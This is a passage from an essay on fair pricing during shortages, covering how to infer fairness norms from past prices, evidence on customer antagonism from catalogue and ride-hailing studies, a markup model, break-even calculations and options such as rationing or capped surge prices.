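This calculation assumes that the shop made a separate decision each day. If the 20 days belonged to five storms and the shop decided once per storm, the chance would be (1/2)⁵, or one in 32. An analyst should therefore count decisions rather than days. In a chain, headquarters may have made one decision for hundreds of stores.

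Odds as low as one in a million do not show that fairness was the cause. The shop may have kept its prices the same because changing them takes work. To check this, the analyst can look at days when wholesale costs rose. Suppose the shop raised its prices on 18 of 20 such days, again deciding separately each time.

| | Increases on storm days | Increases on days when costs rose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if only profit matters | About 10 of 20 | Most |
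| Expected if changing prices is too much work | Few | Few |
| Expected under a fairness norm | Few | Most |
| The shop's records | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

If the work of changing prices had stopped even half of the increases on the second set of days, the chance of seeing 18 or more increases would be about one in 5,000. The records therefore point to a fairness norm rather than the work of changing prices. But several other causes could produce the same pattern, and each needs to be checked separately.

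| Other cause | Why it fits the records | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Storms pass quickly, while higher costs last | A new label is worth the trouble only if the price will last | Whether the shop changes prices for weekend sales, or when demand stays high for months |
| Competition | If an extra unit costs the same to supply, competition keeps the price close to that cost | Shortages in places where the seller has few competitors |
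| A habit of adding a fixed margin to cost | The price changes only when the cost does | Whether the shop cuts prices when costs fall |
| A law or contract | It may forbid increases in an emergency but allow the seller to pass on costs | Prices before the law or contract took effect, or of goods it does not cover |

The 1920 gasoline case is strong evidence of a fairness norm partly because neither competition nor plentiful supply can explain the steady price. Standard Oil of California dominated its market and did not have enough gasoline to meet demand. Supermarkets' steady prices during snowstorms are weaker evidence because competition might explain them.

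The size of a price increase is harder to interpret than whether one occurred. Eyster and colleagues argue that fairness concerns also lead firms to limit increases that higher costs would justify, because customers mistake part of the increase for extra profit. A shop that raises its price by only $1.50 after a $2 cost increase could therefore be responding to the same norm.

People who set prices can also explain their own reasons. Eyster and colleagues cite a 1998 survey by Blinder and colleagues in which managers said they held back on price increases to avoid alienating customers, who object to prices they think unfair. But managers may give researchers a flattering account of their motives. Internal papers written at the time, like those of Standard Oil of California, are more convincing because the people who wrote them did not expect the public to read them.

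### When past prices lead to the wrong rule

Constraint inference treats every profitable action that pricers passed up as evidence of a limit, but the pricers may instead have been timid or mistaken. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. An analyst has to assume something about one to learn about the other.

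Imperfect experts can also shift the inferred limit. In one simulated robot task, the real boundary was at −3.0, but a version of Zhang and colleagues' method placed it at −2.05. They link the error to demonstrations that were further from optimal behaviour.

Price cuts can help identify timid or inattentive pricers, because customers rarely think a lower price is unfair. If a shop also failed to cut prices when a cut would have raised its profit, its managers may not have been looking for better prices. If they regularly made profitable cuts but never raised prices in a storm, inattention is less likely to explain the lack of increases.

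Old records also contain little evidence about new practices. In one of the rooms that Shah and colleagues simulated, the vase was far from the person's usual route. The robot could not infer from the intact vase whether the person cared about it, and broke it on the way to its own goal. Personalised pricing creates the same problem. A shopkeeper who put one price label on each shelf had no practical way to charge every customer differently, so decades of equal prices do not show that she thought unequal ones unfair. If past sellers could not have used a practice, a seller has to ask customers whether they consider it fair.

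Records from sellers that broke the norm are a more serious problem. Scobee and Sastry's method discards a limit if any record violates it, so if one manager doubled prices during one storm, the method would discard the rule against storm increases. Pooling records from many sellers makes such a violation almost certain. In Dinerstein and colleagues' data, the one store in 30 that sharply raised its flashlight prices would be enough to prevent the method from finding the norm that the others followed.

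Other methods tolerate some violations. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated agents that gathered apples beside a river that needed regular cleaning. Each agent assumed that the others mostly followed shared rules while pursuing their own interests. When it saw others act against their own interests, it became more confident that a rule existed. An occasional violation lowered that confidence but did not eliminate it. This approach could learn a pricing norm that 29 of 30 stores follow.

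Inferring the norm from past pricing would not help if most sellers exploited their customers. Someone who looked only at airlines' records, for example, would conclude that no norm forbids higher fares on nearly full flights, although the Dutch survey found that people dislike them. A landlord who always charged captive tenants more would also leave records in which such increases look normal.

In Oldenburg and Tan's simulations, groups of agents that began with different beliefs about the rules came to agree by watching one another. If competing shops' pricing software learned this way, the programs could settle on a rule customers had never accepted.

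A rule learned from old prices can also be too strict, because people may come to accept a practice they once thought unfair. Software trained on prices from before the change would keep enforcing a limit that customers no longer cared about.

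## Estimating what an unfair increase costs

A shop may learn from surveys, simulated customers or past prices that most people would object to a $15 flashlight. Before deciding whether to charge that price anyway, the shop needs to estimate how much money those objections would cost.

Managers tend to assume that unfair price increases would cost them a lot. Eyster and colleagues compiled surveys of more than 12,000 firms in 14 countries that asked managers why they keep prices steady. The highest-ranked explanation overall was a tacit agreement with customers to do so. In the American survey, 64% of firms said customers would not tolerate an increase when demand rose, while 71% said customers would tolerate one when costs rose. Eyster and colleagues also interviewed 31 French bakers in 2007. The bakers refused to charge more at weekends, in the tourist season or while a local competitor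 was on holiday, because they expected customers to get angry and leave. These beliefs do not measure the actual loss, because a baker who never charges more at weekends doesn't find out how many customers would leave.

### Losses that a short price test misses

A chain of 100 hardware shops could test its storm price by charging $15 for a flashlight at 50 randomly chosen shops and keeping the price at $10 at the other 50. If sales at every shop matched the earlier table, the chain would conclude that the higher price is worth $590 a shop, and its pricing optimiser would set the price at $15 in the next storm.

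The $590 is correct for flashlights in that week, but it leaves out the later losses that Okun expected. Those may be in sales of batteries or paint, which an analyst studying flashlight prices would not look at. Most customers may also not know that other shops charge less until somebody compares prices, as happened with Instacart.

Publicity can make even a long test misleading, because it also angers customers who paid the lower price. Suppose a newspaper reports that some shops charge $15 for the flashlights, and every shop in the chain loses $700 of profit over the next year. Each shop that charged $15 would still be $590 ahead of each shop that didn't. The test would make $15 look like the better price, although the chain gained $29,500 from the higher price and lost $70,000 from the article.

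A long test also needs more customers than most shops have. If 80% of customers normally come back within a year and the storm price reduces that to 78%, the chain would need to follow about 6,500 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (using the earlier formula for comparing two vignettes). A single shop could lose one in fifty of its regulars this way without connecting the loss to the storm.

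### A 28-month experiment with catalogues

In *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (2010), Anderson and Simester ran a randomised experiment with more than 50,000 customers of a retailer, enough to look for delayed losses, and followed their purchases for 28 months.

The retailer sold electronics, clothes and books, among other things. According to Time, some customers received a catalogue with discounts averaging 62%, and others received one with discounts averaging 34%. Among people who had previously paid full price, those offered the deeper discounts placed nearly 15% fewer orders than those offered the smaller ones. In the deeper-discount group, 34% ordered nothing, compared with 27% in the other group.

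The retailer lost most from its most valuable customers, who had bought recently and paid the highest prices. Average revenue from them fell by more than $90. The effect spread to other products, many customers stopped buying from the retailer, and the losses continued throughout the 28 months. In all, the retailer lost about $155,000 of profit, or only about $3 for each customer in the experiment, so an analyst who looked at the average could easily have overlooked the loss. Anderson and Simester found the same reaction at a second firm that sold a different kind of product.

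These customers were angry because they had bought something and then saw the same retailer selling it for less. The experiment therefore measures the cost of varying prices, not the cost of price increases alone, so the $90 is not an estimate of what a shop would lose by charging more.

The result is most relevant to temporary increases. A shopper who pays $15 for a flashlight in a storm and sees it for $10 the following week has much the same experience as the catalogue customers. A permanent increase does not create this problem. The comparison is rough even for a storm, because the catalogue customers had paid the regular price, while the storm shopper paid a premium that she may resent more.

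Time's reporter suggested another explanation, that some people take a deep discount as a sign of poor quality. Anderson and Simester concluded that alternative explanations could not account for their results, and their earlier work also counts against the quality explanation. In three field experiments with durable goods sold by catalogue, deeper discounts reduced later purchases by established customers but increased them among first-time customers. If the discounts had made the goods look shoddy, first-time customers should have reacted badly too. First-time customers had no reason to feel cheated, because they had not paid a higher price earlier.

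Anderson and Simester (2008), in *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair*, also report a large field test in which a mail-order firm charged more for larger sizes of women's clothes. Customers who needed those sizes reacted badly, apparently because they thought the difference was unfair, and the premium reduced gross profit by 6% to 8%. These customers compared their price with what other women paid, as Instacart's critics did, so the test does not show how they would have reacted if the firm had raised every price during a shortage.

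Two other studies found less antagonism. *Price Variation Antagonism and Firm Pricing Policies* used data from a firm that had tried several pricing schemes, some of which followed demand more closely than others. Its customers took advantage of the price changes and did not seem to resent them. *Behavioral Constraints on Pricing* (2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which people traded real goods. Charging customers different prices for the same thing did not generally antagonise them. The sellers still overcharged the customers who valued the goods least, to avoid angering those who valued them most.

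Because the results are mixed, a shop cannot assume that a figure from another firm's experiment applies to it. The catalogue studies show that the loss can be large and slow to appear, but they don't show that it always is.

### Complaints that fall on drivers

Angry customers do not always punish whoever set the price. In *Customer Voice on Two-Sided Platforms*, Xu, Wei and Zhu (2025) studied a ride-hailing company whose riders could complain about a surge price by giving the driver a low rating. They used data from millions of rides on China's largest ride-hailing platform, according to the University of Minnesota's *How rideshare surge pricing impacts complaints*.

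On an average trip, surge pricing made the driver 13% more likely to receive a low rating or a formal complaint. If 40 of every 1,000 trips normally led to either, about 45 would at surge prices. Few riders complained because of the surge, but their complaints reduced drivers' later earnings. Xu and colleagues estimated that this loss cancelled about 23% of a driver's immediate gain from the higher fare, so a driver who earned an extra $10 from a surge would later lose about $2.30.

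New drivers have the most to lose, since one bad rating counts for more when they have few others. The platform would miss this harm if it tested a surge price by comparing only fares and trips. The harm could affect the platform later if drivers became less willing to work at the busy times when surge pricing is meant to attract them.

*Customer Voice on Two-Sided Platforms* reports that after the platform capped its surge prices, surges had less effect on complaints and people used the platform more. The weaker effect on complaints suggests that riders had been reacting to the price itself, and not only to the traffic and long waits of busy periods. The increase in usage is harder to interpret, because a cap makes some rides cheaper and people would take more of them even if they did not care about fairness. More rides at lower fares also do not necessarily bring in more money.

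### How often short and long tests disagree

Some companies have checked whether their short tests give the same results as longer ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The platforms' tests typically last three days to three months. Most of the experts thought a change that helps at first rarely turns out to do harm. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

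The experts named three exceptions: changes to the quality of content, such as showing more clickbait; games that extract so much money that players quit; and pricing, but only "where lead-day bias is present".

Lead days are the days between a booking and the stay. In *The Price is Right*, Le and Deng (2023) draw on their work at Airbnb, which suggests nightly prices to its hosts, to describe the bias. In their invented example, one strategy charges a flat $100 for the night of 1 May, while the other starts at $150 and drops to $100 if rooms remain unsold. Airbnb compares the two for three weeks in February.

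| | Flat $100 | $150, later $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue when the test ends | $300 from three bookings | $150 from one booking |
| Revenue by 1 May | $400 from four bookings | $450 from four bookings |

The test shows a 50% loss from a strategy that would have brought in 12.5% more. It is biased towards whichever strategy sells rooms faster. Le and Deng also found that when a test begins, some rooms for the coming weeks have already sold at the old prices, and the most desirable ones may be gone before the new strategy can charge more for them. Both problems appeared in a real experiment from December 2021 to April 2022. The new strategy's revenue looked better as the date of the stay approached, and better for nights in March than in January. To avoid the distortion from earlier bookings, Le and Deng recommend applying new prices only to nights far enough ahead that hardly anyone has booked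 them yet.

Lead-day bias is unrelated to lost trust, and in this example it makes a short test reject a profitable higher price. The pricing exception is therefore not evidence that short tests tend to approve unfair increases. The exception for games is more similar to that problem, because revenue rises until players become fed up and leave.

The general finding should only partly reassure a seller. The workshop mainly discussed changes such as how a platform ranks posts, and two months may be too short to see customers gradually leave a shop. Companies also stop tests with very bad early results, so their collections of long tests contain few failures. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce and conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

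An effect can also keep growing in the same direction. When Pandora, an internet radio service, varied how many advertisements listeners heard, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Similar growth could reverse a pricing decision. A storm price that gains $590 at once and loses $300 of other business within two months looks profitable, but it loses money overall if the total loss reaches $600 by the end of the year.

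Customers can also get used to a new price, in which case a short test exaggerates the harm. The vending machine experiment, by a different Xu, included increases of 3% and 6% on fresh food, and visits recovered as customers got used to the new prices. By the end, the number of items sold and the revenue at the first machines to charge 3% more were not clearly different from what they would have been at the old price. In Xu's simulations, a company that allowed for customers' reference prices earned about 28% more profit than one that relied on a standard price test.

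These price increases were small and weren't prompted by a shortage, and most of the machines had little competition nearby. Customers who get used to paying an extra 25 cents for a salad might still stop buying from a shop that charged them 50% more during a storm.

### How concern for fairness changes the best price

So far the argument has been about customers who leave later. Customers who think a price unfair may also buy less straight away. Eyster and colleagues built a model of this reaction for a seller with no competitors. It uses these symbols:

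| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The price |
| C | What it costs the seller to supply one more unit |
| M | The real markup, P / C |
| Cᵖ | What customers think it costs the seller to supply one more unit |
| Mᵖ | The markup customers perceive, P / Cᵖ |
| F | The fairness factor, which falls as the perceived markup rises |
| Y | The number of units customers buy |
| ε | The percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1% and nobody cares about fairness (more than 1) |
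| φ | The percentage fall in F when the perceived markup rises by 1% |
| γ | How far customers fail to realise that a higher price may reflect higher costs, from 0 (they realise it fully) to 1 (not at all) |
| θ | How strongly customers care about fairness |
| E | The percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1%, including the effect of fairness |

In this model, customers enjoy a product less when they think its price is unfair. Someone who buys Y units gets the enjoyment of F × Y units, so a shovel with an outrageous markup is worth less to her even though it clears the same snow. She buys until one more unit would be worth exactly its price:

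F^((ε − 1)/ε) × Y^(−1/ε) = P

Solving this for Y gives the demand curve:

Y = P^(−ε) × F^(ε − 1)

A higher price now reduces sales in two ways. A 1% increase cuts them by ε% directly. It also raises the perceived markup by γ%, which lowers F by γφ% and cuts sales by a further (ε − 1)γφ%. Adding the two effects gives

E = ε + (ε − 1)γφ

If customers could work out the seller's costs perfectly from its price, γ would be 0 and the second effect would disappear, because they would attribute every price increase entirely to higher costs and never perceive a higher markup. In practice, people attribute part of an increase to profit, so E is greater than ε.

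The seller's best price balances a higher profit on each unit against lost sales. The two are equal when (P − C)/P = 1/E, which rearranges to

M = E / (E − 1)

One sentence in the paper gives this as E/(1 − E), but that is a slip, since it would make the markup negative. The correct form appears earlier in the same paper. Putting the expression for E into it gives

M = 1 + 1 / ((ε − 1)(1 + γφ))

which matches the paper's result. A larger γ or φ makes the denominator larger and the best markup smaller.

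To calculate an actual markup, the model needs a formula for F. Eyster and colleagues use a straight line:

F = 1 − θ × (Mᵖ − ε/(ε − 1))

F equals 1 when the perceived markup is ε/(ε − 1), the markup a seller would choose if nobody cared about fairness. They then assume that customers have got used to the current price and see its markup as this normal one. In that case φ = θε/(ε − 1), so E = (1 + γθ)ε and the best markup is

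M = 1 + 1 / ((1 + γθ)ε − 1)

This also agrees with the paper.

Suppose a snow shovel costs the store $10, and ε is 3, γ is 2/3 and θ is 1 (all invented values). If nobody cared about fairness, E would be 3 and the best markup would be 3/2 = 1.5, for a price of $15. With concern for fairness, E is (1 + 2/3) × 3 = 5, so the best markup falls to 5/4 = 1.25 and the price to $12.50.

The next table shows what happens if the store is used to selling 100 shovels at $12.50 and tries other prices.

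| Price | Sales if nobody cares about fairness | Profit | Sales if customers care | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | 113 | $226 | 122 | $244 |
| $12.50 | 100 | $250 | 100 | $250 |
| $15.00 | 58 | $290 | 38 | $190 |
| $17.50 | 36 | $270 | 14 | $105 |

At $15, customers think the markup has risen from 1.5 to about 1.69, so F falls to about 0.81. The higher price alone would cut sales to 58, and the perceived unfairness would cut them further, to 58 × 0.81², or 38. The increase would therefore lower profit by 24%, although a manager who ignored fairness would expect it to raise profit by 16%.

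A price test can detect this kind of loss because it happens at the till. The test measures E as a whole, so the store does not need to know γ or θ separately. But the single-seller model leaves out future purchases, so it cannot be used to estimate how many customers would buy their paint elsewhere next spring. If some did, the $190 figure would be too optimistic.

In another respect, $190 is too pessimistic. Eyster and colleagues assume that people come to accept a price they have faced for a long time. If the store kept charging $15 until customers thought its markup normal, F would return to 1 and sales would recover to 58. Okun instead expected the reaction to grow over time. The vending machine results fit Eyster and colleagues' model, but the catalogue customers stayed away for more than two years.

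With the values above, the model predicts that a 10% rise in the cost of a shovel would raise the seller's best price by about 8.6% if customers cannot see the seller's costs. In four studies of manufacturers in Sweden, India, Mexico and the United States, a 10% change in costs changed prices by about 4% on average. In laboratory experiments, sellers adjusted prices more after a cost change when buyers could see the costs. Both results are consistent with the model, but other theories also predict that firms will absorb part of a cost increase, so we cannot conclude from the studies of manufacturers that fairness is the reason.

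### The break-even calculation

A store can compare the gain from a price increase with the profit it later loses from customers who leave, without estimating a whole demand curve. If it sells 40 snow shovels after a blizzard at $20 instead of $15, it gains 40 × $5 = $200. If a regular customer is worth $30 of profit a year, losing seven regulars for a year costs $210, which is more than the store gained.

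The general formula is

lost regulars needed to cancel the gain = extra profit / (yearly profit per regular × years they stay away)

In this example, the break-even number of lost customers is 200 / (30 × 1), or 6.7. If customers stay away for two years, losing four is enough to cancel the gain. If each regular brings in only $10 a year, it takes 20 lost customers over one year. Losing two building contractors worth $100 a year each would also cancel the $200, which is a reason to worry about the catalogue experiment's finding that the best customers reacted most strongly.

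The store should measure a customer's yearly value in profit, not sales. A customer who spends $100 a year on goods with a 30% profit margin is worth $30 a year. The store should also account for any sales it loses immediately. If it would have sold 45 shovels at $15 and each cost it $10, its profit would have been $225 at the old price, compared with $400 at the new one. The gain is then $175, and losing six regular customers for a year would cancel it.

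Seven customers are 17.5% of the 40 people who bought a shovel, but only 1.4% of a store's regulars if it has 500. The next table assumes 500 regulars worth $30 each and shows how the yearly loss varies with the share who learn about the higher price and the share who leave because of it.

| Share of regulars who learn about the price | 3% of them leave | 6% of them leave | 12% of them leave |
|---|---|---|---|
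| 10% | $45 | $90 | $180 |
| 20% | $90 | $180 | $360 |
| 50% | $225 | $450 | $900 |

The increase makes money in five of the nine cases and loses money in the other four. If a fifth of the regulars hear about it, the store has a net gain of $20 when 6% of them leave and a net loss of $160 when 12% do.

The catalogue experiment gives a rough idea of how many buyers might leave. Among customers who had paid full price, the share who ordered nothing was seven percentage points higher after the deeper discounts. If 7% of the 40 shovel buyers stopped coming after seeing the price return to $15, the store would lose about three customers, or $90 a year. It would lose money on the increase only if at least four other regulars also left because they had heard about it. A hardware store's customers may behave quite differently from a catalogue's, so this estimate is only a starting point.

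Some of the inputs are easy to find. The till records how many shovels the store sold and at what price, and a loyalty scheme can show what a regular customer spends in a year. The number of customers who left because of the price is much harder to find, since people also stop coming when they move house or a new shop opens nearby. Survey answers about whether people would switch stores are a poor substitute for this number.

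The chance that the increase becomes a public scandal is even harder to estimate, because famous cases do not show how often unfair prices go unnoticed. For a chain, a one-in-1,000 chance of a scandal costing $200,000 has an expected cost of $200, as much as the store gained from the shovels. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $20.

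## Deciding whether to hold the price, explain it or charge it anyway

A store that knew exactly how many customers it would lose by charging $20 for a snow shovel would still have to decide whether to do it. Surveys show what people think is fair, but people can be wrong. They may condemn a price increase that would have brought more shovels to town, or accept a rent increase that forces a poor tenant out of her home.

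The argument over fair prices is centuries old. In *Is the Price Right?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2022) quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that a seller shouldn't charge extra just because the buyer gains a lot from the purchase, since that advantage "is not due to the seller". They also quote John Locke, who wrote in 1695 that the market price is the only measure of a merchant's gain, and that limiting profit to 5% or 10% would end commerce.

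### The case for a higher price in a shortage

Many economists side with Locke for two reasons. A higher price brings in more supply, because a wholesaler has more reason to send flashlights to a town where they sell for $15. It also directs the goods to the people who value them most, which economists measure by what each person would pay.

Suppose the flashlight shop has 150 flashlights when the storm arrives, and each customer wants one. According to the earlier table, 190 people would want to buy at the usual $10, so 40 would go without. Ninety of the 190 would pay $20 or more. If customers arrive in random order, about 19 of those 90 will miss out, while some people who wouldn't pay $12 will get a flashlight. At $15, exactly 150 people would want one, including all 90 who would pay $20 or more.

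However, the shop serves 150 people at either price. Unless more flashlights arrive, a higher price only changes which 40 people go without.

### Who gained from Uber's surge pricing

The supply argument is strongest in ride-hailing, because drivers can respond within minutes. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), in *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, found that drivers who could see a map of surge prices moved towards areas where those prices were higher. Seeing the map raised their revenue on surge-priced trips by up to 70%.

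Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber's data to model riders, drivers and how the app matches them. He compared surge pricing with uniform pricing, under which a fare depends only on the trip's distance and duration.

| Group | Effect of surge pricing, per $100 of gross revenue |
|---|---|
| Riders | $3.57 gain |
| Drivers | $0.98 loss |
| Uber's current profits | $0.50 loss |
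| Total welfare | $2.15 gain |

The total differs slightly from the sum of the three groups, perhaps because it also includes tax revenue, as it did in an earlier version of the study.

Castillo (2020) explains that riders gain most from surge pricing because they value the time it saves more than drivers do, as they are often hurrying to an airport or an appointment. When drivers are scarce, surge pricing also gives rides to the riders who will pay most, rather than to whoever happens to be near a car, as a uniform price does.

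Surge pricing also lets Uber charge less on average. If the price is too low at a busy time, the app sends drivers on long journeys to collect distant riders, which leaves even fewer drivers free. A platform with a single price has to keep it high all week to prevent this. With surge pricing, the platform can keep the price lower and raise it only when drivers are scarce.

Riders at every income level gained, although Castillo could only estimate income from the neighbourhood where a rider seemed to live. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most, especially women. The South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* similarly reports that surge pricing in Guangzhou and Shenzhen helped part-timers who could choose the best hours but reduced full-timers' earnings.

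Castillo's 2020 study of Uber in Houston shows that surge pricing can leave riders better off, even though most of them dislike it. His conclusion that their complaints were not well founded is too strong, because his model values a ride by its price and the wait and leaves out any resentment a rider feels about being charged more. His data also come from early 2017, when Uber had no ride-hailing competitor in Houston, and he could not say how competition would change the result.

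The finding does not justify higher fares in general. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) studied increases in Uber's overall fares and concluded that they probably made passengers worse off, despite shorter waits.

### Income, time and trust

What people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need the good. If the last flashlight costs $15, a customer with $12 and a sick child at home would lose it to a man who can easily afford a third one for his garage. Elias and colleagues cite theoretical work by Weitzman and by Dworczak and co-authors that derives conditions under which price controls and rationing may be better for society, especially when inequality is high.

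Castillo's results answer this objection for Uber, but partly because surge pricing let the company charge less at other times. A shop that adds $5 in a storm and charges its usual prices the rest of the year gives poorer customers nothing in return.

Supply often cannot respond in time either. A driver can cross a city in minutes, but a shop may be unable to restock before the roads close. According to Zhang (2025), a marketing professor at Wharton, critics of Wendy's pointed out that higher prices don't create more burgers at lunchtime. Shops might store more flashlights every autumn if they expected to charge $15 in storms, as an economist could argue, but that helps nobody in the present storm. The shop would also have to buy the extra stock instead of just keeping the extra profit.

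Customers' trust also has value, and raising prices in an emergency can quickly destroy it. In December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a Sydney café, and Uber's fares rose fourfold as the news spread. Elias and colleagues recount that Uber first tried to justify the prices, then apologised and offered refunds and free rides. Castillo found that Uber's usual prices were well below the level that would maximise its short-term profit. He suggests the company expected satisfied riders to be worth more in the long run.

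But protecting trust can make a shortage worse. Elias and colleagues cite evidence from the pandemic that sellers worried about their reputation chose not to raise prices, and that this could leave shelves empty even without price controls.

### An experiment on seeing the trade-off

In spring 2021, Elias and colleagues tested whether people oppose price surges only because they have not thought about supply. Their 7,612 respondents, about half Canadian and half American, each read about a company that faced a sudden rise in demand for one product. In one version, the company charged five times as much. In the other, it planned the same increase, but the government capped the price at its old level. Respondents rated how fair and how moral each version was, then chose the one they would prefer in their own country.

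About half the respondents also read what would happen under each policy. For a drug and a treadmill, the higher price attracted competitors, which brought the price down to $300 a year later. For hand sanitiser and hand moisturiser, it led the company to bring in stock from another region. The price cap prevented both the new competition and the extra stock.

| Product | Price increase | Buyers supplied at the higher price | Buyers supplied under the cap | Preferred the higher price, consequences not described | Preferred the higher price, consequences described |
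|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | $200 to $1,000 | 30%, then 80% a year later | 50% in both years | 11.4% | 33.4% |
| Treadmill | $200 to $1,000 | 30%, then 80% a year later | 50% in both years | 34.1% | 48.3% |
| Hand sanitiser | $4 to $20 | 80% | 50% | 14.1% | 45.9% |
| Hand moisturiser | $4 to $20 | 80% | 50% | 22.4% | 46.1% |

Across the four products, support for the higher price rose from 20.7% to 43.5%. These figures leave out 852 people who read a version that gave no reason for the increase. They answered much like people who had read nothing about the consequences.

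The researchers also varied other details of the stories. Saying that the company's costs had risen added only 4.7 points of support, a much smaller effect than the 1986 surveys suggest. But the stories did not give the size of the cost increase, and few people would believe that higher costs justified charging five times the price. It made no clear difference whether a pandemic had caused the rise in demand, and Canadians answered much like Americans.

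More than half the respondents still preferred the cap after reading about the trade-off. This is easy to understand for the drug, because an average of 55% of patients got it over the two years at the higher price, compared with 50% under the cap, and fewer got it in the first year than under the cap. The sanitiser result is more striking, because 54% of respondents preferred a policy that left half the customers without sanitiser to one that left only a fifth without it.

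Opponents of the higher price mostly wrote about fairness, affordability and companies taking advantage of people. On a scale from −10 to +10, respondents as a whole rated it an average of −4.4 for fairness to customers and +1.8 for fairness to the company. Their judgments of whether it was moral closely followed their ratings of fairness to customers. The Management Science version of *Is the Price Right?* concludes that "a significant divide persists" between economists' reasoning and the public's values.

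In December 2021, 2,538 of the respondents took a second survey, in which everyone read about the consequences. Among those who had not read about them in the spring, support rose from about 20% to about 40%, so the explanation changed some of these people's answers.

The second survey also tested whether people would give up money for their views. Respondents could earn an extra dollar by letting the researchers give a dollar to the Future of Freedom Foundation, which holds that the market price is always just, even after a disaster. About 40% of those who preferred the higher price accepted, compared with 30% of those who preferred the cap. One sentence in the 2023 working paper swaps these two groups, but the rest of the paper makes clear which group accepted more often.

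The donation results show that people's survey answers were related to their donation decisions, but only weakly. Most people who had chosen the higher price also turned down the dollar, perhaps because they did not want to fund a political organisation.

The experiment suggests that a seller who explains how a price surge affects supply may double the share of people who accept it and still leave a majority opposed. The effect could be smaller in a shop, because the researchers told respondents that 80% of customers would get sanitiser, while real customers would hear this from the company that profits.

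### Choices during a sudden shortage

The flashlight shop could respond to the storm in several ways. The figures are again based on 150 flashlights that cost $6 each and 190 people who would buy one at $10.

| Choice | Price | Customers who refuse to pay it | Customers who find none left | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the price and ration | $10 | 0 | 40 | $600 |
| Cap the increase at 20% | $12 | 15 | 25 | $900 |
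| Raise the price and give the extra $5 away | $15 | 40 | 0 | $600, and $750 goes to charity |
| Raise the price and explain | $15 | 40 | 0 | $1,350 |

Holding the price is the safest choice for a shop that depends on regular customers and cannot restock before the storm. The shop gives up $750, but a higher price would not help any more people. It should limit each customer to one or two flashlights, or a reseller may buy the stock and charge the higher price. In March 2020, two brothers in Tennessee were selling hoarded hand sanitiser on Amazon at a large premium, and one of them had 17,700 bottles left. Rationing is also unfair in its own way, because it favours people who live nearby or can leave work early.

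If the shop can get more stock at a higher cost, it can raise the price of that stock by the difference. Suppose a courier will bring extra flashlights overnight for an additional $3 each. The shop could sell the 150 on its shelf at $10 and the new ones at $13, keeping its usual $4 profit on each. Dual entitlement allows this, and more people get a flashlight. A shop that can do this has little need for the other choices. An economist might object that $4 is too small a reward for ordering stock that may not sell if the storm turns away. A shop that agrees could count expected losses on unsold flashlights as a cost.

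Giving the extra money away should remove much of the objection, as it did for the doll auction in the 1986 survey. The people who most want a flashlight get one, and nobody can accuse the shop of profiteering. But a poor customer is still priced out, and the shop earns no more than it would have at $10.

A ride-hailing company can instead pass the extra money from a surge to its drivers. Uber's average commission in Castillo's Houston data was 26.3%, so if a surge added $10 to a fare, the company would keep about $2.63. If it passed on the full $10, it could truthfully describe the surge as the cost of paying drivers more. It would then earn no more from a trip during a shortage than from an ordinary one, and riders would have less reason to suspect it of welcoming shortages.

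Capping surge prices prevents the most shocking fares, such as the fourfold ones in Sydney. Complaints about surges on a large Chinese platform fell after it introduced a cap. Honolulu, New Delhi and Singapore have capped or banned surge pricing. But a cap takes effect when drivers are scarcest, which is when too low a price wastes most of their time. A fairly high cap for ordinary busy evenings and a freeze in emergencies would keep most of the benefit of surge pricing. The freeze would lengthen waits during an emergency, so the company might have to pay drivers extra from its own funds.

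Charging the full price and explaining it makes most sense when the higher price will quickly increase supply. The explanation should then tell customers how they benefit, for example that a car will arrive in six minutes instead of twenty. A shop with a fixed stock can't offer a benefit like that. It could say that charging $15 saves flashlights for those who need them most, but customers may object that the price favors people with more money. If the shop still prefers charging $15 to rationing, it should expect most people to object, and the extra revenue has to justify losing some customers.

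### Lyft's alternative to surge pricing

In April 2025 Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, told shareholders that surge pricing was "deeply unpopular with riders", although economists love it and it looks great from inside the office (Risher, 2025, *CEO David Risher's annual letter to shareholders*). Risher sometimes drives for Lyft, and one morning he picked up a commuter named Anne who woke early to check fares before deciding whether to go to work. She went in if the fare was $20 and stayed at home if it was $40, but found the choice hard at about $30.

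Lyft tried to attract more drivers to reduce the shortages that cause surge pricing. It guaranteed them at least 70% of what riders paid each week, after external fees, and added pay for delays. It also expanded Price Lock, which lets riders fix the price of a trip they take often. By Lyft's own calculation, riders paid over $400 million less in surge charges in 2024 than they would have at 2023 levels. The company also had a record number of rides and its first full year of profit by standard accounting rules.

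Lyft changed many things at once, so its results don't show that less surge pricing caused the growth. It also kept some surge pricing, and by June 2026 it was defending demand-based prices against Consumer Reports. But its approach avoids much of the conflict between Castillo's findings and riders' complaints. Recruiting more drivers first gives a platform less reason to raise fares on a busy night, whereas holding fares down without adding drivers makes riders wait longer.

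Fixed prices and passes suit people like Anne, who know which trips they will take, but others may choose badly. In a study of large subscription experiments at Lyft, John List and colleagues (2026) found that many frequent riders turned down subscriptions that would have saved them money, and that some subscribers rode too little to break even. A company that offers a pass as an alternative to surge pricing could therefore tell frequent riders how much the pass would have saved them last month.

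For peaks that come at regular times, a seller can publish a schedule instead. A ride from the suburbs might cost $20 before 7 a.m. and $28 between 7 and 9 every weekday, so Anne could decide the night before. The seller would still need a rule for unexpected peaks, such as those caused by a blizzard or a broken-down train, and could publish that too.

### When an off-peak discount is honest

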